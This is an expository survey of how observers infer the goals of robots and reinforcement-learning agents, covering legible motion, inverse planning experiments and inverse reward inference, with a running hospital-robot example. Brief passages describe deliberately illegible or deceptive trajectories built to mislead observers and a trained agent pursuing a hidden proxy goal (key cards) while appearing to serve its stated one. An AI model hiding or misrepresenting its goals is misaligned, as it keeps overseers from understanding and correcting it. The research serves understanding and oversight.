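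In other systems, the user's reactions set the goal-selecting state. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that first learns a set of policies for different preferences. It then watches the user's face and listens for sounds of displeasure, and switches to another policy if the current one seems wrong. They stress that this is "strictly not a learning process", since the policies stay fixed. The agent may also switch gradually, moving to the closest policy each time, which they expect to look more stable to the user. That would not help the porter much, because with only two routes the robot still changes abruptly at w = 0.625, however small the steps in w.

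*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related agent that apologises when it detects displeasure and then selects a new policy. Bystanders can tell from the apology that something is about to change, but not which objective will now have more influence.

### What else could explain the change

When a porter sees the robot leave its usual route, it may have moved on to its next sub-goal rather than switched objectives. A move to the next sub-goal should follow something the robot has completed, such as picking up a card, and taking the card away should send it back to the cabinet. A switch between objectives can happen halfway along a corridor with nothing completed. Comparing trips at the same stage of the errand therefore helps to tell the two apart. If the robot is carrying medicine to the ward on both trips, progress through the errand can't explain why the routes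 differ.

Random exploration is another possibility. Agents in training often take random actions to see whether they work better. These usually look like isolated wrong turns, whereas a switch affects a whole series of actions. If one step in ten were random, the probability of five consecutive steps all being random would be 1 in 100,000. Randomness is harder to recognise when the agent picks a whole route at random. A robot that took the direct route with probability 0.4 on every trip would have the same long-run averages as the steering robot. The order of the trips would still help to distinguish them, because the steering robot never takes the direct route twice in a row, and the random robot would go thirty trips without doing so only about 2% of the time.

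People may also attribute purposes to an agent that it does not have. In an interview study, *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning agent crossing a frozen lake. One inference was that the agent wanted to explore and understand its environment. Another was that it aimed to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward did not include safety. Someone who interpreted the hospital robot's behaviour in terms of safety could easily mistake an exploratory detour for a switch to prioritising safety.

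Further learning changes the agent's values or its policy, while a switch changes only which values or policy it acts on. One can distinguish them by restoring the earlier weight, battery level and running average. The agent should return to its old route if it had only switched, but may not if it had learned.

An agent that returns to an old route once has not necessarily switched objectives. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), a thesis on multi-objective Q-learning, plots which policy an agent rated best after each training episode. Policies that failed to meet the required threshold were repeatedly rated best, evidently because the agent's estimates were inaccurate. An observer could mistake this for alternation between objectives. The test therefore needs repeated trials in which the route changes whenever the weight does. If the route still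 varies after an engineer freezes the network's parameters, learning can't be the cause. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes such agents succeed or fail when outcomes are partly random.

Finally, the robot may have detected something the porter can't perceive, such as a wet patch or a radio message. To check, the hospital could send a second robot of the same model, but with a different history, down the same corridor. If it also takes the detour, the cause is probably in the surroundings. If it doesn't, the first robot's internal state is more likely the cause, though a faulty sensor could also explain the difference.

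These two explanations can overlap. Dazeley and colleagues list an observed change in the environment as one possible cause of a change of goal. A wet patch could make the robot drive around it, or it could make the robot give safety more weight for the rest of the afternoon. Mopping the floor would distinguish the two cases, because a direct response to the patch would end once the floor was dry, while a change in the robot's priorities could continue.

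### Is it really one fixed utility?

An agent that changes routes arguably never changes its aim, because it changes routes to maximise a single utility function that combines speed and safety.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example in which an agent's best action depends on the reward it has already received. The agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), each with probability one half. It then arrives in the same state either way and chooses whether to add (4, 0) or (0, 4). Its utility is always the smaller of the two totals, which rewards balance. If the agent started with (4, 0), it should add (0, 4), and vice versa, for totals of (4, 4) and a utility of 4. A policy that ignores the first reward chooses wrongly half the time and averages a utility of 2.

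The best action thus depends on the visible state and the rewards so far, which researchers together call an *augmented state*. Given the augmented state, the agent follows one unchanging policy. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) notes that memory can always be made part of the state. The weight w can be too, even if a technician changes it by hand.

The objection is therefore formally correct, but trivially so. If the state includes everything that affects an agent's action, one can award a point for whatever the agent does in each state and nothing for anything else. Any deterministic agent then maximises a fixed utility, however chaotic it looks. This doesn't help the porter predict the next turn unless he knows the variables that went into the state.

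An observer can sometimes work out the missing variables. A porter who knows the steering robot's target and has logged all its trips can calculate its average and predict its next route. In Vamplew and Foale's example, though, the missing variable is the result of a random event, so an observer who didn't see which reward the agent received can only guess.

The agent's own record of its rewards may also be wrong. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on past rewards must keep receiving them after training, which may be impractical if they came from motion-capture cameras in a laboratory. They suggest training a model to estimate the missing rewards, but in their example it would estimate the first reward as (2, 2), the average of the two possibilities, and the agent would again choose wrongly half the time. Similarly, the hospital robot could accurately report its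 goal-selecting state and still be wrong about what happened. It might announce that it is being careful because its safety average is low when there were no near misses.

Knowing the utility function is also of limited use without knowing the period it covers. Mertens and colleagues distinguish between applying it to each step, to the total for an episode, and to the average over many episodes. In their example, a program assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. The most skilled worker receives an average dose of about 17.5 units a day on the worst task. Daily harm rises most steeply around 25 units, so a program that considers each day separately keeps that worker on the task. Over a 30-day month, the dose adds up to 525 units, well above the corresponding monthly figure of 400, which gives a program that considers the whole month a reason to rotate the staff. Mertens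 and colleagues argue that a responsible employer should consider all these timescales together, which existing methods don't do. A worker who knows only that the program "keeps exposure low" can't tell whether to expect the same task tomorrow.

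## Behaviour that reveals its goal

A porter who can't read a robot's goal-selecting state has to infer its goal from its movements, and some movements make the goal clearer than others. A robot bound for the right-hand branch of a corridor can keep to the middle until it reaches the fork, or it can drift to the right well beforehand. It ends up in the same place either way, but the porter can tell sooner where it is going if it drifts early. Roboticists call this quality *legibility*. They have studied it with people since 2013 and more recently have tried to build it into agents trained by reinforcement learning.

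### A reach for one of two cups

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two inferences that people make about a moving robot. People who know the robot's goal can guess how it will move, and motion that matches their guess is *predictable*. Motion is *legible* if people who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

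Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one. The most efficient path is almost a straight line, and anyone who knew the target would expect it. But for the first second, the arm could just as well be reaching for the left-hand cup. If the arm swings out to the right before closing in, an observer can rule out the left-hand cup early. The swing is therefore legible, but it isn't predictable, because someone who knew the target wouldn't have expected the detour.

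Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, planned movements of this kind by maximising a score:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, and P is the probability that an observer assigns to it after seeing the path so far. In the model used for P, a goal is more likely the more the movement has reduced the effort still needed to reach it. The weight f(t) is larger near the start because the goal of almost any movement is clear by the end. The result is a weighted average of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal along the path.

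With invented numbers for the two cups, the calculation looks like this:

| Time | Weight | P(right-hand cup), straight reach | P(right-hand cup), swing to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 seconds | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weighted average | | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Planning researchers use a third term, *explicability*, for behaviour that fits the observer's model of the agent. The swing is explicable to an observer who thinks the arm keeps clear of things it might knock over, but not to one who thinks it always saves effort. Explicable behaviour need not be predictable. If a vase stands exactly halfway along the straight path, passing it on the left and passing it on the right make equal sense, so the observer can't tell which the arm will do.

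Predictability and explicability both assume that the observer has a goal in mind for the agent. *Explicability?* (2018), a comparison of these terms, points out that the observer may have the wrong goal in mind and still find that the behaviour matches her expectations. For example, a porter who is sure that the robot is going to the charger will see nothing odd as it heads towards the ward.

### Tests with people

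In the 2013 studies, people watched online videos of the robot and did not have to work with it. Dragan and colleagues found that predictability and legibility sometimes conflicted, as their mathematical model had implied. Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggerating the motion increased legibility as long as the path stayed within a set distance of the expected one. Beyond that distance, viewers became confused and less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. The model of the observer does not include this limit, so the planner needs an extra constraint to stop it from swinging the arm ever wider.

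In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had eighteen participants, only five of them with a technical background, fill tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant did the task with *functional*, *predictable* and *legible* motion, in varying order. Functional motion came from a planner that searches at random for any path without collisions.

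The third order was the test, with the remaining cups close together and far from the robot. With legible motion, participants identified the right cup in 33% less time than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups were well apart, legible motion made no difference.

Fifteen of the 18 participants finished the whole order sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Videos showed some participants starting early and then looking back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve preferred the legible motion, although their ratings of trust, safety and fluency were not significantly higher than for predictable motion.

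The comparison with functional motion is less fair, because Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each reach and picked the least legible one to show the harm a deceptive path can do. Participants read purposes into these random paths. One said the robot "appeared to be searching before selecting a cup", and another that it had "tricked me".

Participants also misjudged their own expectations. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the straight reach, and some said, incorrectly, that the straight reach first went towards the wrong cup. When Dragan and colleagues asked 16 other people online to imagine the movement before watching it, with no task to do, they chose the straight reach about 70% of the time. People who can coordinate easily with a robot seem to conclude afterwards that it moved as they would have expected. Users' ratings of a robot's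 predictability may therefore measure how well the work went.

A more recent experiment suggests that tests with simulated observers can overstate the benefit to people. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that a person steers by hand while it infers the person's target and helps. The robot moves in a way that shows which target it has inferred, so the person can let go sooner. In simulation, this cut the user's effort by 47%. With 15 people and 150 trials, it cut effort by 27%, which is still useful but only a little more than half the simulated reduction.

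### Building legibility into a trained agent

An arm that reaches for cups has goals with known positions, and its planner can measure the distance to each. A reinforcement-learning agent may have neither, so researchers define legibility by actions. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use what they call a *policy-legible Markov decision process*. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards.) It contains several possible objectives, each with its own reward function. The agent first learns to pursue its objective efficiently. It then trains on a different reward, which is the probability that an observer would give to that objective after seeing one state and one action:

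r_leg(s, a) = P(true objective | s, a)

Suppose a robot at the fork turns right 90% of the time if it is going to the ward or the charger, and 10% of the time if it is going to the pharmacy. An observer who thought all three equally likely would, after a right turn, give the ward a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or 0.47. After a left turn, the probability would be only 0.09. A ward-bound robot therefore gets a higher reward for turning right, but neither turn helps the observer tell the ward from the charger. The robot can make that clear only further along, by edging towards the ward door. This reward is also based only on the current step, so a porter who has watched the whole trip has more evidence than the formula includes.

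In 2022, Persiani and Hellström, in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, proposed a method that leaves training alone. They take an agent that has already learned several policies and subtract a penalty from the Q-value of any action that the other policies would also make likely:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(true policy | s, a)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the added term can only lower the value, and α sets by how much. Suppose a ward-bound robot can drive down the middle of the corridor, with a Q-value of 8.1, or more slowly along the right-hand wall, with a Q-value of 7.6. An observer gives the true policy a probability of 0.5 after seeing the robot in the middle and 0.9 after seeing it along the wall. With α = 1, the values become 7.41 for the middle and 7.49 for the wall, so the robot drives along the wall. With α = 0.5, they become 7.75 and 7.55,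 so it stays in the middle.

An engineer can change α without retraining the agent, but the effect of a given value depends on the scale of the rewards. If the engineer doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same, but the penalty counts for half as much, and at α = 1 the robot goes back to the middle.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on an agent that moves through tunnels scattered with coloured patches and obstacles. Under each of its four policies, the agent earns 1 point for every cell of one colour and loses 10 points if it hits an obstacle, which ends the run. Over 200 runs at each setting, a higher α made the agent steer around patches of the wrong colours.

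| α | Share of available reward, own colour | Share of available reward, other colours | Runs without a collision | Average probability of the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 87% | 0.51 |

An observer guessing blindly would give the true policy a probability of 0.25. At α = 1, the agent kept most of its reward, and after a single action the observer gave the true policy a probability 1.6 times as high as without the penalty. Persiani and Hellström say that performance drops noticeably only at high values of α. That is fair for the reward, but collisions rose from about 1% of runs to about 5% at the lowest α they tried, an increase that would matter in a hospital.

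No people took part. The simulated observer used the agent's own network and rule for choosing actions, so it knew exactly how the agent would behave under each policy, which a porter doesn't know. *The Mirror Agent Model*, a later overview by the same researchers, repeats the tunnel results and describes a user study of verbal explanations. Participants read parts of a robot's plan and guessed its goal. They identified the goal much faster when the program chose the most informative actions to mention than when it listed them in forward or reverse order. This supports the use of well-chosen explanations but doesn't show whether people would have understood the agent in the tunnel.

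### What legibility costs

Legible behaviour usually takes longer, so it is worthwhile only if it saves somebody else time. Faria and colleagues tested whether it does in teams of two simulated agents. A leader knew the order in which the team had to collect six items of food, and a follower had to infer the next item from the leader's movements. Neither could pick up an item alone. The researchers ran 250 simulations on each of seven grid sizes, once with an efficient leader and once with a legible one.

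On grids up to 8 × 8, the follower recognised the next item half a step to one step sooner with a legible leader. On the larger grids, it recognised each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner. The team finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grids and took about the same number of steps on the other two (38 against 39, and 54 against 55). The paper calls the follower's gain on the smallest grid significant at p = 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

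Faria and colleagues then replaced the food with seven prey that run away. On a 10 × 10 grid, two hunters with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with about 113 with an efficient leader. On a 15 × 15 grid, the follower still recognised the next prey sooner with a legible leader, but the hunt took just as long. On a 20 × 20 grid, legibility affected neither recognition nor the length of the hunt. The researchers suspect that a leader who chases its prey directly gives the others less time to bunch together, which makes up for being harder to read. They suggest that an agent might switch between legible and efficient behaviour depending on the situation. An observer would then find it hard to tell an agent that has stopped signalling from one that has changed its goal.

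Revealing the goal can take many more than a few extra steps. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe a method they first presented at a workshop in 2021. It uses a standard planning program to generate up to 200 different plans that reach the same goal, then picks the one that best distinguishes this goal from three others to a simulated observer. They tested it on ten problems in each of nine standard domains.

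In a campus domain, the legibility score rose by 32% for plans that were 10% longer. In a logistics domain, both the score and the length of the plans tripled. In the blocks world, where a robot stacks blocks, the score rose 2.4 times while the plans became more than six times as long. Some of them contained loops, which repeat actions only to make the goal clearer. In an intrusion-detection domain, the most legible plan scored no higher than the shortest. Persiani and Hellström could prevent the long plans and loops by penalizing each extra step, but a penalty large enough to keep plans short also removed nearly all the gain in legibility.

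An agent rewarded for legibility can also have little reward left for finishing its task. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that once the observer strongly believes in the right goal, the remaining rewards become small, and the planner has difficulty finding a policy that works properly without an additional reward.

### Revealing the sub-goal or the final goal

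All these methods treat the goals on the observer's list as mutually exclusive, so evidence for one counts as evidence against the others. This works when the arm will take only one of two cups, but it causes trouble for an agent with sub-goals. When the hospital robot sets out for a key card, it is both heading for the cabinet and on its way to deliver medicine to the ward, but these methods can give only one of those goals a high probability.

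Suppose a porter at the fork thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to the pharmacy or the ward, and each step costs 0.5 in the model Dragan and Srinivasa used. The robot turns left for the cabinet, which is beside the pharmacy door, so each step takes it closer to the pharmacy and further from the ward. The model gives the ward a probability of 27% after one step, 12% after two and 5% after three. If the robot turns off sooner to make its sub-goal clearer, the porter will be convinced of the wrong final goal even earlier. He might tell a waiting nurse that the medicine isn't coming.

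The porter would do better with a list of errands instead of places. "Restock the pharmacy" and "take medicine to the ward" both begin with a left turn, and each step to the left reduces the remaining work for both by the same amount. The probability he assigns to the ward errand therefore stays at 50% until the robot comes out with the medicine. He isn't misled, but he learns nothing about the final goal from even the most legible approach to the cabinet.

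Dividing a task into reusable pieces makes an agent's goal harder to recognise. Dietterich's taxi agent, for example, collects every passenger in the same way, wherever the trip will end. To reveal where it was going next, it would have to learn a separate way of collecting passengers for each destination, and would lose some of the time saved by dividing the task.

The order of the sub-goals can sometimes reveal the final goal when movement cannot. Faria and colleagues give the example of two people assembling a cabinet with drawers. If one of them gathers all the pieces of the frame before joining any, the other can see that the first is building the frame and start on the drawers. Fetching the pieces one at a time would be just as correct but less informative. Similarly, the hospital robot could collect the ward's own tray before fetching a card. This works only when the task allows a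 choice of order, and a card always has to come before the locker.

None of the experiments settles how to balance the two. In Faria and colleagues' teams, the leader signalled the next item in a sequence, which was exactly what its follower needed. Persiani and Hellström leave agents with sub-goals to future research. They suggest that, for such agents, the model of the observer may have to represent plans as well as reactions to the current state.

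Objectives such as speed and safety raise a different difficulty because they have no location. The penalty on shared actions has an advantage here because it compares policies, so the two candidates can be a cautious policy and a hurried one. But it can reveal a switch between them only where the agent can choose an action that the two policies would not share. In a corridor with one sensible route, the robot would have to add a difference to its behaviour, perhaps by slowing down at doors with no one nearby.

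### Legible to whom

Which goal the robot should reveal depends on who is watching. A porter pushing a bed needs to know the robot's current sub-goal, a nurse waiting on the ward needs to know its final goal, and someone who may have to stop it needs to know both. One movement can't meet all these needs equally, so it makes sense for the robot to show its next turn through its movement and its destination through a label or a voice.

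People also see different things from different places. A swing to the right is obvious from behind but looks like a slight wobble from far down the corridor. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans movements for several observers at once. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, the best path changes when the observer has only a 50% chance of seeing each step. In the logistics domain of the planning experiments, the gain in legibility fell from 3.1 times to 1.7 times when the simulated observer missed a fifth of the details. In the intrusion domain, it rose slightly as the observer missed more.

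The robot has to estimate which goals the observer considers possible, and it can be wrong. *Explicability?* notes that the observer's set of possible goals may not include the real one. Suppose the porter considers only the pharmacy, the ward and the charger, while the robot, like the agent that hoarded keys, is after the cards themselves. The probabilities he assigns to those three goals have to add up to 1, so when the robot approaches the cabinet, he becomes almost certain that it is going to the pharmacy. A clearer movement would only make him more confident in the wrong answer. The robot would still conclude that it had revealed its goal, because its model of the porter includes the cabinet as a possible goal.

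Adding "something else" to the list helps the porter stay cautious, but he then needs some idea of what a robot with an unlisted goal would do. Adding more named goals makes them harder to tell apart. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook on planning, defines a weaker target for such cases. A plan is *j-legible* if what the observer has seen by the end of it is consistent with at most j goals. A trip that leaves only the ward and the charger as possible goals is 2-legible. This may be enough for a nurse deciding whether to clear a table, but the definition applies only to the end of the plan, so the robot doesn't have to reveal anything early.

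The list has a further weakness for trained agents, because a legibility reward relies on reward functions that a designer wrote. It trains the robot to move in a way that distinguishes the designed goal from the other designed goals. If training has instead produced a network that pursues key cards, the legibility reward doesn't detect this, and the robot may keep signalling "ward" on trips that no longer have much to do with the ward. The penalty that Persiani and Hellström add after training is a little safer because it compares the policies that the agent actually has. It lets an observer identify which policy is running, but the designer still chooses that policy's name.

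Designers can also make an agent's goal harder to read. If α in the penalty is negative, the agent prefers actions that its other policies would also take. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* defines illegible motion as the opposite of legible motion, which can mean keeping the observer undecided for as long as possible or quickly leading them to a wrong answer. In its example, the agent moves towards a decoy before curving towards its real goal. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also extends her formalism to deception. An agent trained only to do its task well has no reason to reveal or hide its goal, so how much its movements reveal depends largely on the layout. An efficient reach is legible enough when the cups are far apart, but a more skilful arm is no easier to read when they are close together.

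## Inferring goals that may change or contain sub-goals

The legibility scores that planners maximise depend on a simulated observer that infers an agent's goal by finding one that would make its movements sensible. Cognitive scientists call this *inverse planning*. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions to achieve it. The simulated observers had a list of goals and assumed that the agent kept to one throughout. The porter can't assume this about the hospital robot, which may be on its way to a sub-goal or may change objectives halfway along the corridor.

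### Bayes' rule at the fork

Inverse planning needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. A model in which the agent always takes the best action is too strict, because one wrong turn would rule out a goal for good. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, instead assume that the agent is *noisily rational*, which means that it usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

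P(a | s, g) ∝ exp( β Q(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s to an agent with goal g, and β sets how reliably the agent takes the better action. The ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. For a robot at the fork with medicine for the ward, turning right was worth 8.1 and turning left about 6.6. If β is 0.9, the robot turns right 80% of the time. If β is 3, it turns right 99% of the time, and if β is 0, it turns at random and an observer learns nothing from watching it.

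Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the *prior*, the probability that the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the actions. Suppose the robot's tray has a lid, so the porter can't see whether there is medicine inside. He thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to the pharmacy or the ward, and then it turns left, towards the pharmacy. A robot going to the pharmacy would turn left with probability 0.8, and one going straight to the ward would do so with probability 0.2. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the probability that the robot is going to the pharmacy is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

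But the robot may also turn left because it needs a key card before it can take anything to the ward. If the porter divides the ward's prior equally between going there directly and going via the cabinet, the calculation changes:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a left turn | Product | Probability after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 61.5% |
| Ward, directly | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 7.7% |
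| Ward, via the cabinet | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 30.8% |

The pharmacy falls from 80% to about 62%, although the porter has seen exactly the same turn.

Goals that can change have a different effect, because they make earlier steps weaker evidence of the current goal. Suppose the porter has only the two original hypotheses and now gives the pharmacy a probability of 0.8, but there is a 0.1 chance that the robot swaps goals before its next step. The probability that the robot will then be heading for the pharmacy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the robot takes another step to the left, the probability rises to 0.92, compared with 0.94 if its goal could not change.

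Allowing for change matters more when the robot turns round. Suppose it takes ten steps to the left, each four times as likely if it is going to the pharmacy as if it is going to the ward, and then heads back to the right. A porter who assumes a fixed goal needs ten steps to the right to return to even odds, while one who allows a 10% chance of change at every step gives the ward a 72% probability after two. The drawback is that the second porter never becomes more than about 96% sure of the pharmacy, however long the robot keeps going left. If he allows a 30% chance of change, the limit is 88%.

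### Three experiments with mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people make inferences like these. Participants watched a small circle move through a maze, leaving a trail behind it. The researchers said it was a member of an intelligent alien species. They compared people's judgements with four models, all of which allowed for some noise in the alien's movements:

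- The *fixed-goal* model assumes one goal throughout and treats every detour as noise.
- The *changing-goal* model allows the alien to change its goal after any step.
- The *sub-goal* model allows one stop on the way to a final goal.
- The *last-move* rule looks only at the latest step and favours whatever the alien has just moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 short animations in which the alien could be heading for any of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. They did so even though its latest steps fitted both places equally well. If it then stepped towards B, people switched to B at once.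 The last-move rule did not reproduce the first inference because it leaves out the earlier path, while the fixed-goal model did not reproduce the second because it still gave full weight to the detour.

In the second experiment, 16 other people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had "in mind" at an earlier, marked point. Their answers varied along the path, whereas the fixed-goal and sub-goal models each predict a single answer for the whole path, because in both models the final goal never changes.

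In the third experiment, 23 people saw the alien make up to four complete trips to a single visible goal and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. One route was direct and the other passed through a place where the alien had seemed to stop off before. People predicted the indirect route more confidently when the earlier detours were longer and when several trips from different starting points had passed through the same place. When the path bent only to get around a wall, they did not infer a stop.

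| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Sub-goal | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal, during the trip | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal, after seeing the path | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new starting point | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The numbers are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, calculated so that a model doesn't score higher just for having more adjustable parameters. The changing-goal model did best on the first two tasks, though it was only slightly better than the last-move rule on the first. Most of those animations didn't distinguish the models, and the differences came mainly from a few mazes with gaps. The sub-goal model clearly did best on the third task. The fixed-goal model failed there because it always predicted the direct route, while the changing-goal model treated each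 apparent stop as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more changes.

The second result depends somewhat on the wording of the question and on the modelling. Asking what the alien had in mind at one moment invites people to think of goals that change, and the researchers had also told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go. The best fit assumed that goals changed far more often than in the first experiment (0.65 compared with 0.25, where 0 means never and 1 means that the alien chooses again after every step). In the 2007 paper, which reported the same two kinds of task, Baker and colleagues' sub-goal model reached 0.78 on the retrospective task, so the margin by which it loses depends on how it is built.

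People apparently don't rely on one fixed idea of what a goal is. In each experiment, the model that best matched their judgements also assigned the highest probability to the animations. Baker and colleagues suggest that people first infer the kind of goal and then the specific goal. This would be useful in the hospital, where a porter who has watched the robot visit the cabinet on many trips should start to think of its errands as having several stages.

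Baker and colleagues point out a danger in this flexibility. With enough sub-goals, an observer can fit any path perfectly, since every wobble could be a visit to somewhere. Bayes' rule provides some protection because a more complicated goal starts with a lower prior. Suppose the porter initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the robot has business at a certain side door. The robot then passes close to the door, which is four times as likely if it has business there. The probability rises to only about 4%, so it should take several such trips to convince him.

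### Working out how many sub-goals there are

The maze experiments allowed at most one stop. In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015) asked whether people could also work out how many sets of sub-goals an agent has and which sub-goals each set contains.

The experiment used a warehouse with nine items in three rows. Each job had a destination and one or more hidden lists of items to deliver there. Each list had at most one item from each row, and the worker followed one list on every trip. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps, so walking over an item did not prove that the worker wanted it. After practising on an example job, 29 people recruited online looked at eight paths for each of 22 jobs and stated how many lists the job had and which items were on them.

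In one job, every path included item 5 along with something else. People correctly inferred a single list containing only item 5, because the workers had taken detours to reach it. In another job, none of the paths involved a detour, so each made sense without any list. People still identified two lists, one with item 1 and one with item 3, because efficient paths were unlikely to keep passing through just those items by chance.

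The researchers' model reproduces this reasoning by giving new lists a low prior probability. For each of the eight paths, a list has a higher prior probability if it already explains many of the others. If a single list explains the other seven, the prior odds against a new list are 7 to 0.015, or about 470 to 1, so the model adds a list only when the path fits the existing one very badly. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.973 with the proportion of people who chose each list. The correlation was 0.644 for a model that treated each path separately, 0.495 for one that assumed workers wanted everything they picked up, and 0.267 for one that scored each list by the share of paths that included its items.

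A helper with this skill could assist with a task it has never been told about. Nakahashi and colleagues simulated a helper that studied a worker's earlier paths, watched the start of a new trip and fetched one of the items it expected the worker to need. After seeing only a few paths, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the lists. Helpers that used the other models were less useful and less consistent.

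No people took part in the simulation, and its workers always followed the best path for their list. In the experiment with people, participants knew beforehand that hidden lists existed and what form they took. A nurse watching the delivery robot, by contrast, has to discover that it runs errands in stages and what might count as a stage. If she already knows both, she may learn a great deal from watching eight trips.

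### From aliens to trained agents

These experiments show that people draw consistent and fairly sophisticated inferences about agents that move efficiently towards visible goals. The maze correlations measure how closely people agreed with a model, not how often they named the right goal. The researchers also told participants that the moving circle was intelligent and, in the first two experiments, labelled the places it might want to reach. It is unclear how well people would infer the goals of trained agents, whose mistakes can be very different from a person's.

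A noisily rational agent makes its mistakes at random, but a trained network may make the same mistake in the same place every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that inferences that assume random noise go wrong when mistakes repeat. Suppose the robot passes close to the side door on five trips. If the porter treats the trips as independent, he multiplies the odds by 4 for each one, and the probability that the robot has business there rises from 1% to 91%. If the detour comes from a quirk of the network that appears whenever the robot reaches that spot, the other four trips add almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 4%. People infer sub-goals from consistent detours, so a consistent fault will look to them like a sub-goal.

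How badly observers misjudge the robot's goals may depend on how they infer them. Baker and colleagues leave open whether people apply a general theory of rational action or imagine planning the route themselves. People who apply a theory could learn that the robot has peculiar habits and allow for them, whereas people who imagine being in its place will expect it to notice whatever a person would, such as an open locker.

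Hilpert and colleagues interviewed nine people about a trained agent, the Q-learner on the frozen lake. The interviewees made 264 statements about what was going on, of which 23 concerned the agent's goals, 36 what it knew, 50 how it made decisions and 18 how it learned. One interviewee thought the agent was trying "to avoid the ice", although it had to walk on the ice and avoid the holes. The interviewee may have meant the holes. Another thought the agent had not realised what it was supposed to do.

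The instructions asked participants to comment on the learning process, so the small share of goal statements doesn't mean that people rarely think about goals. The study shows that people readily attribute goals to a trained agent, but it doesn't measure how accurate they are, because the researchers sorted the statements by subject without marking them right or wrong.

A later version of the paper adds a second study, in which 34 people watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Participants judged fairly well how quickly each robot was learning. As training progressed, they were much less likely to say that the robot wanted to learn about its surroundings. This time Hilpert and colleagues explained the robots' objectives and rewards in advance, so the study can't show whether people would have worked out the goals by watching. Even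 so, some participants thought the arm wanted to place the medicine safely or control its force better, although its reward depended only on distance, plus a large bonus for reaching the target.

### Many rewards fit one policy

More observation would correct some of these errors. But suppose the porter has recorded what the robot does in every state, so that he knows its entire policy. To work out its goal with certainty, he would still need at least two assumptions: that only one goal fits the policy, and that he knows how the robot gets from a goal to an action.

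The first assumption is false in general. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal for that reward. They found that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal, because every action is equally good.

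Some of the other possible rewards are more plausible. A robot that earns 10 points for reaching the ward door with medicine will drive down the corridor exactly like one that earns 10 points for delivering it inside. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a convention and doesn't show what the agent was after. If the door is one step before the delivery point, a right turn at the fork beats a left turn by 1.7 under the door reward and by 1.5 under the delivery reward, because the points arrive sooner. On that comparison, the rule would select the door reward even if the hospital had rewarded delivery.

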